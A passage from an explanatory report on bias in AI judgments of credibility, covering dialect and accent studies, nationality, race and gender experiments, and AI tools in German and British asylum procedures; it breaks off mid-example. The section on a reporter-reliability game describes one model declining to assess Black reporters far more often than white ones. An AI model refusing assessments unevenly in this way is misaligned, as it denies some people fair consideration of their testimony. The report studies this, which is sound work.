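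These texts were very different from testimony because people introduced themselves in a few bland sentences, with nothing at stake and nobody contradicting them. Dialect might affect a model's judgment less when the model also has a detailed account and some evidence, or more when the subject is a crime. Fifteen introductions is also a small sample, and applying a list of rules to standard sentences may produce text with more AAE features than people usually use in writing.

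If a gap of this size carried over to veracity judgments, so that AAE added 14.2 points to both the detection rate and the false accusation rate of the tool in the thousand-claimants example, the tool would wrongly flag about 40% of honest AAE speakers. It would flag AAE speakers more often than others, and each flag would be weaker evidence of lying, because the tool's likelihood ratio for them would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2.

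**Names.** In the other experiment, Törnberg inserted 200 first names typical of Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans into 211 short self-introductions, changing nothing else. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about each person, giving about four million answers in all.

Names had much smaller effects than dialect. Every model rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with White names, by 7.6 points on average, and every model also favoured Black names, by 3.1 points. Most models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined (by 6 points) and slightly more aggressive (by 1.2 points). They rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident, and people with Hispanic names as more likely to be poor.

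Names hardly affected credibility. Three of the questions covered the person's credibility, the message's credibility and the person's trustworthiness. Across four minority groups and 19 models, only two of the 228 comparisons on these questions were statistically significant. One model rated messages from people with Asian names slightly more credible, and another rated people with Hispanic names slightly less trustworthy.

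Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to reject job applicants because of their names, the easiest kind of bias to check for, and have overcorrected. Dialect is harder to spot. Part of the difference may simply be that a name changes one word of a text, while a dialect changes most of its sentences. Either way, someone who checks a credibility tool by swapping names could find almost nothing wrong, even if the tool penalises everyone who writes in AAE.

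### Other dialects, and two speakers at once

The prejudice extends beyond AAE to German dialects. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Alemannic, with versions in standard German. They showed ten models a passage by each of two writers and asked which writer various adjectives fitted. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that the dialect writer always gets the stereotyped adjective, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" and another model scored 0.99 for "careless".

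Honesty was not one of the traits. The closest was carelessness, since a model that rates a witness as careless might give less weight to their account of details such as the time or the colour of a jacket. Surveys find that Germans think of dialect speakers as friendly, but several models in this test linked them with unfriendliness.

To test whether the models' bias was only a reaction to text that looks wrong, Bui and colleagues corrupted standard German passages with random typing errors and stray words. Except on friendliness, all the models showed more bias against real dialect than against the corrupted text. They seem to stereotype, treating dialect as a sign of a kind of person.

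A court case or a quarrel usually involves more than one speaker, and comparing speakers may increase dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 of the tweet pairs from the earlier research. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models sometimes saw one tweet at a time and sometimes saw the AAE and standard versions together.

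When the models rated one tweet at a time, they gave the standard version better ratings on nearly every trait. The gaps generally grew when the models rated the two versions side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by 52%. Telling the models which tweet was in AAE usually widened the side-by-side gaps further, so the labels did not lead them to correct for the bias. Some other versions of Meta's Llama model did not consistently show larger gaps in side-by-side ratings unless the prompt named the dialects.

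Kondapally and colleagues didn't test credibility, so their result shows only a risk that models will believe AAE speakers less. For example, if a landlord writes to a chatbot in standard English and pastes in a tenant's AAE messages, the model sees both dialects together, and the tenant may seem ruder and less articulate than if the model had seen the messages alone. The same thing may have happened in Törnberg's experiment, where the models received texts in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects. The credibility gap it found could therefore be smaller for a model that reads a single statement.

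### When the model works from speech

Speech adds two problems. Software may wrongly transcribe a speaker with an accent or dialect, so a model then judges words the speaker didn't say. If a model processes sound directly, the voice itself may affect its judgment, even when it recognizes every word correctly.

**Transcription errors.** Bui and colleagues cite earlier research showing that automatic speech recognition performs worse on dialects. People also mistranscribe dialects. Hofmann and colleagues list mistranscription in criminal cases among the harms AAE speakers face, and Tunley summarises research describing similar cases in Australia, Africa and Britain.

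A small transcription error can make an honest speaker look like a liar. The man who accounted for his evening said that he reached the station "about ten past six, no, later". If the software misses the pause, the transcript may read "about ten past six, no later". This turns his correction into a firm claim, and camera footage of him arriving at half past six would then seem to show that he lied. A coder using Criteria-Based Content Analysis would also miss the correction, which should have counted in his favour.

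Errors like this can happen to anyone, but people whose speech the software handles badly will seem to contradict themselves more often, and to give vaguer accounts where the software has dropped a detail. A model that reads only the transcript can't tell a speaker's contradiction from a transcription error, though someone with the recording can if they understand the accent and think to check. Removing bias from the model doesn't fix this problem, because an unbiased model would still wrongly conclude from the transcript that the speaker had contradicted themselves.

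Audio models process the sound of speech, including the accent. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) warns that moving from text to speech may amplify models' existing biases. The effects measured so far are mostly modest.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested audio models with questions spoken in six accents and used a language model to compare the answers. Answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won 31.6% of their comparisons, the lowest share of any accent. The models were almost equally polite to everyone (88% of respectfulness comparisons were ties), so the answers differed mainly in how useful the advice was. Eighteen people who ranked the answers also tended to put those for Eastern European and Chinese accents last, but the differences were not statistically significant.

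*VoiceBBQ* (2025) tested two audio models with spoken questions that invite stereotyped answers, in American and British voices. Most scores were close. On questions about nationality where the passage supplied the answer, one model was right 55.3% of the time for American voices and 55.6% for British ones. But on questions that combined race and social class, the same model scored 38.9% for American voices and 63.4% for British ones. American and British accents both have high status in English, so small differences between them are weak evidence of how a model treats a Nigerian or Vietnamese accent.

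These experiments measured the quality of answers and the use of stereotypes, not whether a model rated the speaker as honest. There seems to be no published test of how audio models rate the honesty of accented speakers. A fairly simple one would have actors who speak naturally in two accents record honest statements and lies, with the same wording in both accents. Researchers would then compare how often the model labeled honest statements as lies in each accent. Comparing how often it caught the lies as well would show whether an accent only makes the model more suspicious or also makes it worse at telling lies from truths.

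Until someone does this, the human studies are a poor substitute. Listeners may doubt an accent because it is hard to follow, but a model may not experience any similar effort. It may instead have learned stereotypes from its training data, and could then rate speakers as least credible when their accents have the worst reputation, however clearly they speak. Asylum authorities that use software to recognise an applicant's dialect face a separate problem, because they treat the dialect itself as evidence of origin.

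### What could reduce the effect?

The obvious remedy for dialect bias in text is to rewrite every statement in standard English before a model judges it. The matched-guise experiments suggest that this would raise the ratings of AAE speakers, since the standard version in each pair is in effect a rewrite of the AAE version. The experiments don't show that the model's judgments would be more accurate, because nobody knew which texts were honest.

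Rewriting can also change the evidence. Suppose a witness says, "He be at the garage Tuesday nights." In AAE, this means that he is usually there on Tuesday nights. A careless rewrite might say that he was at the garage on Tuesday night, which turns a remark about his habits into an alibi for one evening. If a phone record then places the man elsewhere that night, the witness looks like a liar. Even an accurate rewrite may remove the hesitations, corrections and odd phrases that methods for coding a statement's wording rely on. And if only one side's statement is rewritten, that side may sound more polished, or more rehearsed, than the other.

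Giving a model a written transcript instead of a recording would prevent it from reacting to an accent. This might not reduce accuracy much, since Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies about as well from transcripts as from full recordings. But a transcript keeps the grammar of a dialect and may contain transcription errors. It may not help the speaker with human readers either. *Accented Speakers May Find It Advantageous to Speak Up in Court*, a conference poster by Dolph, Robb and colleagues (2011), reports that people rated testimony about a car accident more favourably when they heard it in a Hispanic or Middle Eastern accent than when they read it. Even an accented voice may convey something that helps a witness.

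Warnings are easy to give but unreliable. Lev-Ari and Keysar's warning helped speakers with mild accents but not those with heavy ones, who presumably needed it most. Kondapally and colleagues told models to be fair to both dialects, which reduced the bias in most cases, but the results varied with the prompt's wording and between runs. An instruction that mentions dialect could also make the bias worse, since naming the dialects often increased it.

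Retraining hasn't solved the problem yet. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give each AAE tweet the score the model had originally given the standard version. This narrowed the gaps for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. When it rated them side by side, the gaps narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. More data or a larger model might work better. But even a model that scored both dialects equally could still be wrong about who is lying.

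A user can apply the matched-guise test to a single case. Someone who speaks the dialect well writes a standard version of the statement, and the model judges each version separately, several times. If the verdict changes with the version, the user should discard it. If it stays the same, dialect probably didn't decide it, but the model may still be wrong for other reasons. The check takes skilled work for every statement, and it can't detect a transcription error that appears in both versions.

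It may be better to have a model list the claims in a statement that a phone record, a camera or another witness could confirm, rather than rate the speaker. The model could still misread a claim made in an unfamiliar dialect, but it would have fewer chances to penalise the speaker for seeming uneducated, and mistakes in the list would be easier to find than bias in a score. The person checking the list against the recording would need to understand the dialect. Courts would have to arrange for that because, as Tunley notes, they generally provide interpreters for foreign languages but not for dialects.

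## Do nationality, religion, race or the kind of complaint change a model's verdict?

Telling a model who is speaking can change its verdict on the same words, sometimes in unexpected directions. In one experiment, models agreed less with opinions when told the author was Chinese. In others, they convicted White defendants more often than Black ones and tended to side with women in quarrels. Most of this research measures agreement, preference, blame or guilt rather than whether a model believes someone. In the experiment that comes closest to a sound test of belief, one recent model often declined to assess speakers described as Black, but trusted them slightly more than White speakers when it did.

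In all these experiments the prompt states the person's identity, so the model doesn't have to infer it from an accent or dialect.

### The same opinion from another country

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) used four models that developers have since replaced: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a 2024 version of Mistral Large. The models wrote 4,800 short opinion statements on 24 topics, from mask rules to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, with only the stated author changing. The prompt either named no author or attributed the statement to an AI model, "a person", or a person from France, China or the US.

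Average agreement was above 90% when no author was named. Naming a Chinese author lowered it in all four models. Across all topics, the drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, at 6.2 percentage points. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

The effect depended on the topic. There was no visible bias against Chinese authors on the environment. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with Chinese authors and slightly less with American ones. American authors received the least agreement on healthcare.

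The models' explanations suggest why nationality changed their scores. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, because it expected a Chinese author to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. Germani and Spitale conclude that the scores reflect an assumption that people share their government's position, so statements that don't fit it score lower.

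A listener can think that a speaker is wrong about Taiwan without doubting that she means what she says. The model was told only to rate its agreement with the text, so a score of 0% could reflect a judgment about credibility ("a Chinese person wouldn't really think this") or just about policy ("this contradicts Chinese policy"). If it reflects a judgment about credibility, the model might also doubt a Chinese witness who says that he lost his job for supporting Taiwan. His nationality might make the story seem implausible to the model, although dissidents exist and are the people most likely to have such a story.

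### Choosing between immigrants

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date, to act as a US immigration officer and choose between two invented applicants. They ran 10,000 pairs, randomly varying nine details such as education, job plans and country of origin. They write that most countries made no significant difference, but this is true only of GPT-3.5. Three of the nine countries differed significantly from India, the comparison country, for GPT-3.5, and five did for GPT-4.

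The table converts some of their results into the odds of choosing an applicant over an otherwise identical Indian applicant. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with the same details. Asterisks mark significant differences.

| Country | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.22* | 1.58* | 1.32* |
| Poland | 1.15 | 1.39* | 1.40* |
| Mexico | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.78* |
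| Sudan | 0.73* | 0.93 | 1.36* |
| Iraq | 0.53* | 0.91 | 1.43* |

People strongly disfavoured Iraqi applicants, while GPT-4 favoured them. Yet when Mao and Zhao interviewed the models, their answers suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. A model's answers about a nationality may therefore be a poor guide to its choices. Language mattered far more than nationality. Using an interpreter instead of speaking fluent English cut an applicant's odds with GPT-4 by about 86%.

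These choices show which people a model would prefer to admit, but not whether it judges them credible. In one interview answer, though, GPT-3.5 wrote that several earlier tourist visits might cast doubt on the sincerity of an asylum claim, since the applicant could have applied before.

A model's preferences can also change with the language of the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score universities, cities and travel destinations in six languages. GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 out of 10 in English and 10 in Chinese. The study measured bias as how far the scores in each language departed from the model's overall pattern. GPT-4 was generally least biased in English, but Claude's university scores were less biased in German, Japanese and Korean than in English, and GPT-3.5's travel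 scores were most biased in English. University scores are weak evidence of how a model judges people, but the result is still a good reason to test a model in the language people will use it in.

### Sexual assault complaints

Rape myths are false beliefs that shift blame for sexual violence onto victims, such as the belief that women lie about being assaulted. *Associations between defensive victim-blaming responses (DARVO), rape myth acceptance, and sexual harassment* describes consistent evidence linking these beliefs to mock jurors' judgments. Models could learn the same beliefs from what people write.

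*Reproduced by the Machine* (2026) looked for rape myths in models' responses to ten scenarios in which someone shared another person's intimate images without consent. According to a summary by the medical education site Omnicuris, all four models mainly blamed the perpetrator. Grok 3's answers were the most consistent with rape myths, particularly in complicated scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the least. Claude 4 Sonnet often gave no answer when the images were more explicit. The scenarios presented the offence as fact, so the study tested how models assign blame, and a model that did well could still disbelieve a complainant whose account is disputed.

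*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation. The researchers gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced, an eight-page transcript of an invented sexual assault trial that other researchers had used with human mock jurors. They used 24 versions of the transcript, which varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers, and how many years passed before the alleged assault was reported. They collected 2,304 responses.

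The models rated guilt as more likely than the human jurors did (an average of 64%, compared with 59%) but convicted less often (in 21% of cases, compared with 49%), so they seem to have required stronger proof. The table shows how each detail changed the odds of a guilty verdict.

| Change to the case | Effect on the odds of a guilty verdict |
|---|---|
| White defendant instead of Black | 1.6 times as high |
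| Dentist instead of landscaper | 1.25 times as high |
| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | 1.6 times as high |
| Five accusers instead of one | 18 times as high |

Race and occupation are not evidence of guilt, so those two differences are biases. The human jurors had also been harsher on White defendants. Five people who independently accuse the same man are better evidence than one, although Sun and colleagues call the models' reaction to the number of accusers a logical fallacy. Courts often restrict such evidence because jurors may give it too much weight, as the models may have done. The case is invented and has no correct verdict, so nobody can say how much weight was too much.

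The models also rated the accuser's credibility from 1 to 7. The rating rose when there were other accusers and was hardly related to the defendant's race or job. A longer delay in reporting lowered it only slightly, but more clearly lowered how strong the models judged the accuser's memory to be. The models seem to have treated a late report more as a problem of accuracy than of honesty. That is more reasonable than believing the myth that real victims report at once, but it still counts against honest complainants who report late.

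Which job counted against a defendant could change with the format. When o1-preview saw two transcripts that differed only in the defendant's job, it consistently picked the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. In separate trials, the models as a group had been harsher on the dentist.

### When the defendant speaks

The JuryBench benchmark tests how models react to a defendant's own account. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had GPT-5.4 write 500 disputed criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then played jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. They gave more than 400,000 verdicts, some based on the case alone and others after the models also read a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant justified the act, expressed remorse or asked for sympathy.

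The statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model, and made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models. Alibaba's Qwen3 chose a more serious verdict 19% of the time and a lighter one 11% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash chose a more serious one 5% of the time and a lighter one 15% of the time. Some simulated jurors read remorse as an admission, so a defendant who is innocent but sorry that someone died could damage his case by saying so.

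The harsher verdicts don't necessarily show distrust, though. In one of the cases, a woman whose partner died of a stab wound says that he came at her with a bottle and she reacted. Her account supports self-defence, but it also confirms that she stabbed him, so a juror who believes her might reach a harsher verdict than one who heard nothing from her.

Simulated jurors were also more lenient towards defendants whose background suited the jurors' politics. As Wu intended, the models played partisan jurors when asked to, but this doesn't show what they would do without an assigned personality.

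### What a sound test needs

To test whether a model believes Nigerians less than Danes, for example, researchers need statements they know to be honest or false. They can show the model each statement twice, changing only the speaker's stated nationality. For each nationality, they then count how often the model calls the honest statements lies and how often it calls the false ones lies.

Each part of this design rules out a different mistake. Real Nigerian and Danish applicants have different stories to tell, so the evidence has to be identical. If the Nigerian is also a pastor and the Dane a student, nobody can tell which detail mattered. Without ground truth, a gap between the versions shows that nationality affected the verdict but not which verdict was wrong. And a single accuracy figure can hide the harm, as in this invented result for equal numbers of lies and honest statements:

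| Stated nationality | Detection rate | False accusation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 70% | 20% | 75% |
| Nigerian | 80% | 30% | 75% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it labels honest Nigerians as liars 1.5 times as often as honest people in the other group. A verdict of lying is also weaker evidence against a Nigerian, with a likelihood ratio of 2.7, compared with 3.5 for the other group.

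None of the experiments described so far meets all these conditions. Germani and Spitale changed one detail at a time, but opinions about Taiwan have no ground truth in this sense. Sun and colleagues kept the trial constant but had no true verdict. Mao and Zhao varied details at random, which can separate the effect of nationality from that of education, but they asked about admission rather than honesty. Wu gave each defendant a different statement as well as a different background.

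Even less is known about the effect of religion. There seems to be no published test that changes only a speaker's stated religion and measures whether a model believes them. Törnberg's finding that Arab names hardly affected credibility ratings is weak evidence that religion has little effect, because a name is an unreliable sign of religion.

### A speaker whose reliability is known

The closest thing to a sound test is a game in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026). One urn contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and the model has to judge which urn the chips are coming from. It sees one chip, and a simulated participant draws a second and reports its colour. Reports are true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to estimate the participant's reliability from 0 to 1.

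Suppose that 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, compared with 30% in the blue urn. If a reporter is right 80% of the time, the chance that they report "red" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% for a chip from the red urn and 38% for one from the blue urn. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so a "red" report should raise the probability that the chip came from the red urn from 50% to 62%. If the model treats the reporter as right only 50% of the time, both chances become 50% and the ratio is 1, so the report leaves the probability at 50%.

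Arnold and colleagues changed only the description of the reporter, using 22 versions such as "a Black male professor", "a French participant" and "another participant, who is left-handed". They ran 6,600 sessions with six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some at both low and high reasoning effort. Many answers were exactly 0.5 and almost none were just above it, so they treat 0.5 as declining to assess the reporter rather than mild distrust. The table gives results for five of the models.

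| Model and reasoning effort | Declined, Black / white reporter | Average trust when assessed, Black / white |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 |

Luna had the largest gap. Counting every session, it estimated white reporters' reliability at 0.78, close to the true figure, and Black reporters' at 0.69. The pattern was far from universal. Terra declined white reporters more often, and Opus never declined anyone. Sonnet's gap in declining was not statistically significant.

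Luna's explanations often mentioned impartiality or the lack of a track record. But it had no track record for white reporters either, and it usually assessed them anyway. A Black reporter whose accurate information is ignored receives less credibility than they deserve. This may not be testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, which requires prejudice, because the cause may be training meant to prevent prejudice.

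An average reliability score can hide differences in how often a model declines to assess people. Luna declined to assess a Black male professor in 27% of sessions and a white one in 10%. Both still received an average score of 0.77, because Luna gave the Black professor higher scores when it did assess him. Researchers who excluded the declined sessions would therefore find a bias in his favour.

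How often a model mentions identity when it explains declining a reporter depends on the wording as well as the group. Luna declined "Indigenous" reporters in 67% of sessions but mentioned identity in only 3% of its explanations, while it did so in 65% of its explanations for declining "Black" reporters. When the researchers ran OpenAI's models in Spanish, 70% of the explanations for declining an *afrodescendiente* reporter mentioned the word, and none did for *negro*. A test that uses a single label could easily miss a bias that another label would reveal.

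Arnold and colleagues also tried two remedies on Luna at low effort. Warning it that reports "are not always accurate" raised the share of Black reporters it declined from 34% to 72%, and the share of white reporters from 13% to 37%. When told to ignore the description, it declined between 63% and 93% of reporters in every group, including those with no description. The researchers succeeded by running twelve rounds with the same reporter, scoring the model's estimates and revealing after each round whether the report was true. By the last rounds, the racial gap was below 0.02 in at least four of the five configurations tested. That remedy suits a moderator who hears from the same people every day, but a witness usually testifies once, and often nobody learns whether the testimony was true.

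In the game, the evidence stays the same, one cue changes, and the truth is known. True and false reports read the same, so the model can't tell them apart and its false accusation rates aren't informative. The game instead measures how much trust a speaker gets in advance. A label might have less effect when a witness has a long story and a motive to lie, because the model would have much more to consider.

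### Do models overcorrect?

Several of these results favour groups that people often treat worse. Opus overestimated the reliability of both Black and white reporters (the true value was 0.8), but more so for Black reporters. GPT-4 favoured Iraqi applicants, and the simulated jurors were more lenient towards Black defendants.

Models' verdicts also favour women. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 quarrels from a Reddit forum where readers decide whether the poster is at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in versions that varied the gender of the poster and the other party. Four models, including GPT-5 mini, then gave verdicts.

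Changing a person's gender altered 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured the woman. Making the poster a woman cut the odds of blaming her by 9% to 52%. Making the other party a woman had a larger effect, multiplying the odds of blaming the poster by 2.7 to 9.2. That effect was stronger in disputes about relationships and communication and weaker in family disputes.

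In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models excused him when the partner was a man, and three blamed him when the partner was a woman. Changing the partner from a man to a woman also turned a same-sex couple into an opposite-sex one. But verdicts still favoured women overall when the poster was a woman, where the same change turned an opposite-sex couple into a same-sex one.

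If this carries over to judgments of honesty, the woman who asked a chatbot about her flatmate and the electricity bill would benefit both from being a woman and from her flatmate being a man. But Sharma and colleagues measured blame, and the models had no reason to doubt the facts in the posts.

"Overcorrection" implies that developers trained the models to avoid prejudice and went too far. That plausibly explains Luna's refusals. It is less certain elsewhere, because people also tend to rate women more favourably, and models may have learned this from them. Sun and colleagues asked their simulated jurors how worried they were about appearing racist. In the main analysis, the answers didn't explain the harsher treatment of White defendants, although they helped explain it in a second analysis. A stereotype linking White men with sexual offences explained some of the harsher treatment.

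Whatever the cause, believing one party in a dispute more usually means believing the other less. Users can avoid some of the problem by leaving out identities that are irrelevant to the facts. Luna at high effort ignored a report in 13% of sessions when it had no description of the reporter, and in 77% when the reporter was a Black elementary-school boy. But some complaints make no sense without the identity. For example, a model can't assess a man's account of racist abuse at work if the prompt leaves out his race.

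## How does AI affect whether asylum seekers are believed?

Asylum authorities use AI to identify applicants' dialects, summarise their interviews and look up conditions in their home countries. Officials still decide whom to believe, and these tools don't assess honesty, unlike the lie detectors that researchers have tried out at EU borders. But the tools affect what officials read and ask, and a mistake can make an honest applicant seem inconsistent. Nobody seems to have measured how often that changes a decision.

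### Why so much depends on the applicant's word

Someone who flees an armed group rarely has a document proving that it threatened them, and may not have a passport. Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025), by the legal scholars Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen, argues that credibility judgments therefore influence the outcome disproportionately. Officials also have no clear, binding standards for making these judgments.

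Refugee law makes some allowance for missing evidence. The main question is whether the applicant would face persecution after returning home, and a fairly low risk is enough. In 1987 the US Supreme Court wrote that an applicant with a 10% chance of persecution could still have a well-founded fear. Facts about the past usually have to meet the higher standard used in civil courts, which is that they are more likely true than not.

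EU law also gives applicants the benefit of the doubt about facts they can't document, provided that they have made a genuine effort to support their claim, explained what is missing and given a coherent, plausible account. They must also be credible in general, so an official who sees one apparent contradiction may stop giving them the benefit of the doubt about everything else.

The order in which officials apply these standards can also change the outcome. Suppose an official thinks an applicant's story is 40% likely to be true, and that if it is true, the applicant has a 50% chance of being persecuted. If a false story means no risk, the overall risk is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, well above one in ten. An official who weighs everything together could grant asylum. An official who must first decide whether the story is more likely true than not would reject it at 40%, without assessing the risk.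 Under the second approach, a single apparent contradiction can decide the case.

### What goes wrong without AI

Officials often compare what an applicant said at registration, in the main interview and on appeal, and may treat differences as signs of lying, although honest people's accounts change too. In a 2002 *BMJ* study, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner interviewed 39 Kosovan and Bosnian refugees in England twice about the same events. Discrepancies were common, especially in minor details. Among refugees with severe post-traumatic stress, the number of discrepancies increased with the time between interviews.

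German authorities took an average of 12.2 months to decide a case in 2025, according to osna.fm's *Germany's BAMF Asylum Delays Spike to 12.2 Months*, and the legal information service EIN reported that year that British appeals took nearly 50 weeks. Such delays can create inconsistencies that officials later hold against honest applicants.

Interpreters can also introduce errors. Suppose a Syrian man says that armed men came to his home in "first Tishrin", the Syrian name for October, and again in "second Tishrin", or November. An interpreter who grew up with different month names could easily confuse the two.

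Translation software adds another risk. Verfassungsblog's *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (2025), by Adensamer and Jung, reports that, according to aid organisations, Austrian border guards use it to talk to migrants. Applicants have a right to a human interpreter in the main interview. If the man first spoke to a guard through an app, a translation error might make the two records differ even if he said the same thing both times, and neither he nor the guard could have spotted it.

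Officials' expectations also matter. Hertz and colleagues cite research in which outcomes varied with a judge's politics, experience and gender, a pattern some scholars call "refugee roulette". They also describe a "culture of disbelief" in many countries, where officials start out suspicious even though statistics often show that most applicants are entitled to protection. The adaptive account of lie detection predicts that people who expect lies will have a lie bias, a tendency to judge statements false. An AI tool could therefore make mistakes and still improve on current decisions.

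### Dialect recognition in Germany

No country seems to use every tool described here, but the Syrian man's case shows where each would be used. In Germany, software would analyse his speech before anyone interviewed him about why he fled. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) introduced its dialect recognition system, DIAS, in 2017. Manzotti recounts in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* that the office was under pressure after a German far-right extremist obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian.

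If the man has no valid passport, an official dials an internal number and the man describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes in his own language. The software compares his pronunciation, how often he uses different speech sounds and his sentence structure with statistical models of each dialect. It then reports a probability for each dialect. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), by Juliane Beck, gives the example of 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi (North African). DIAS covers five groups of Arabic dialects, along with Dari and Farsi, and labels anything else as another dialect or language.

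Many people in eastern Syria speak varieties closer to Iraqi Arabic than to the Levantine Arabic of Damascus. The software could therefore identify the man's dialect correctly and still contradict his true account of where he comes from.

The dialect recognition software also makes ordinary mistakes. *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the German government's 2022 answer to parliament, put the recognition rate at about 85% for Arabic dialects, 73% for Dari and Farsi, and 78% for Pashto. BAMF dropped Pashto the following year. By late 2023 the Arabic figure was 87%, according to the government's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. Both answers give one figure for all five Arabic dialects, which would hide poor performance on any one of them.

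The 2022 answer does show how often DIAS failed to support the applicant's account, by stated nationality:

| Stated nationality | 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 10.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Algeria | 9.1% | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Iraq | 12.9% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| Syria | 27.0% | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Egypt | 18.2% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Sudan | 36.0% | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | too few cases | 8.7% | 72.2% |

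Some of these applicants may have lied. Syrians had a good chance of protection in those years, which gave others a reason to claim to be Syrian. But it is hard to believe that the share of false claims to be Yemeni rose from 9% to 72% within months. A change in the software, or in who took the test, seems more likely, although the number of Yemenis was small. DIAS also has no model for Yemeni or Sudanese Arabic, so it can only classify these speakers as a neighbouring group or as "another dialect".

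BAMF had 6,680 training recordings of Levantine Arabic, more than three times as many as for any other Arabic group, so a shortage of recordings doesn't explain why DIAS failed to support Syrians' claims about ten times as often as Moroccans'. It had only 614 recordings of Dari. Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplied most of the training data, told AlgorithmWatch for *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software* that he was sceptical about training a machine to classify spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto, though he is not an expert on these languages.

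A rough calculation illustrates why a mismatch proves little. In the first half of 2023, 19% of results did not support the applicant. Suppose that DIAS contradicts 13% of applicants who give their true origin, in line with its 87% recognition rate, and 87% of those who give a false one. About 8% of applicants would then have given a false origin. Of every 1,000 applicants, DIAS would contradict 190, about 120 of whom would be telling the truth. The true error rates are unknown and probably vary by nationality, so these figures are only illustrative.

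BAMF puts the result in the man's file, and the interviewer uses it to prepare questions about his origin. An older internal instruction, published by the German transparency site FragDenStaat, requires interviewers to raise any contradiction and let the applicant explain it. If serious doubts remain, BAMF can commission a separate language report, but it does so only in exceptional cases and keeps no count of them. The government describes a DIAS result as an indication of origin with no value as proof.

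The chance to explain should help the Syrian man, who can point out that his town is near Iraq, but it helps less if the applicant can't say why their speech is unusual. Manzotti also objects that the result comes before the applicant's testimony and could prejudice the interviewer, and that a dialect reflects where someone has lived rather than their legal nationality. According to Beck, BAMF could not say exactly how officials weigh the result and does not properly train them in the software's limits. A university evaluated DIAS in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in June 2026.

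The EU's asylum agency plans a common language detection tool, inspired by the German one. Manzotti expects border authorities to use it in the first screening, where a result could send an applicant into a faster procedure with fewer safeguards.

### Summarising the interview in Britain

The British Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages, for the officials handling the cases. The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer by the minister Alex Norris (2026). *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

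Suppose the Syrian man gives this answer in his interview:

"They came in October, I think, but I was ill then and I'm not sure. They only asked questions. In November they came back and took my brother."

A faulty summary might read:

"The applicant claims that armed men came to his home in October and took his brother."

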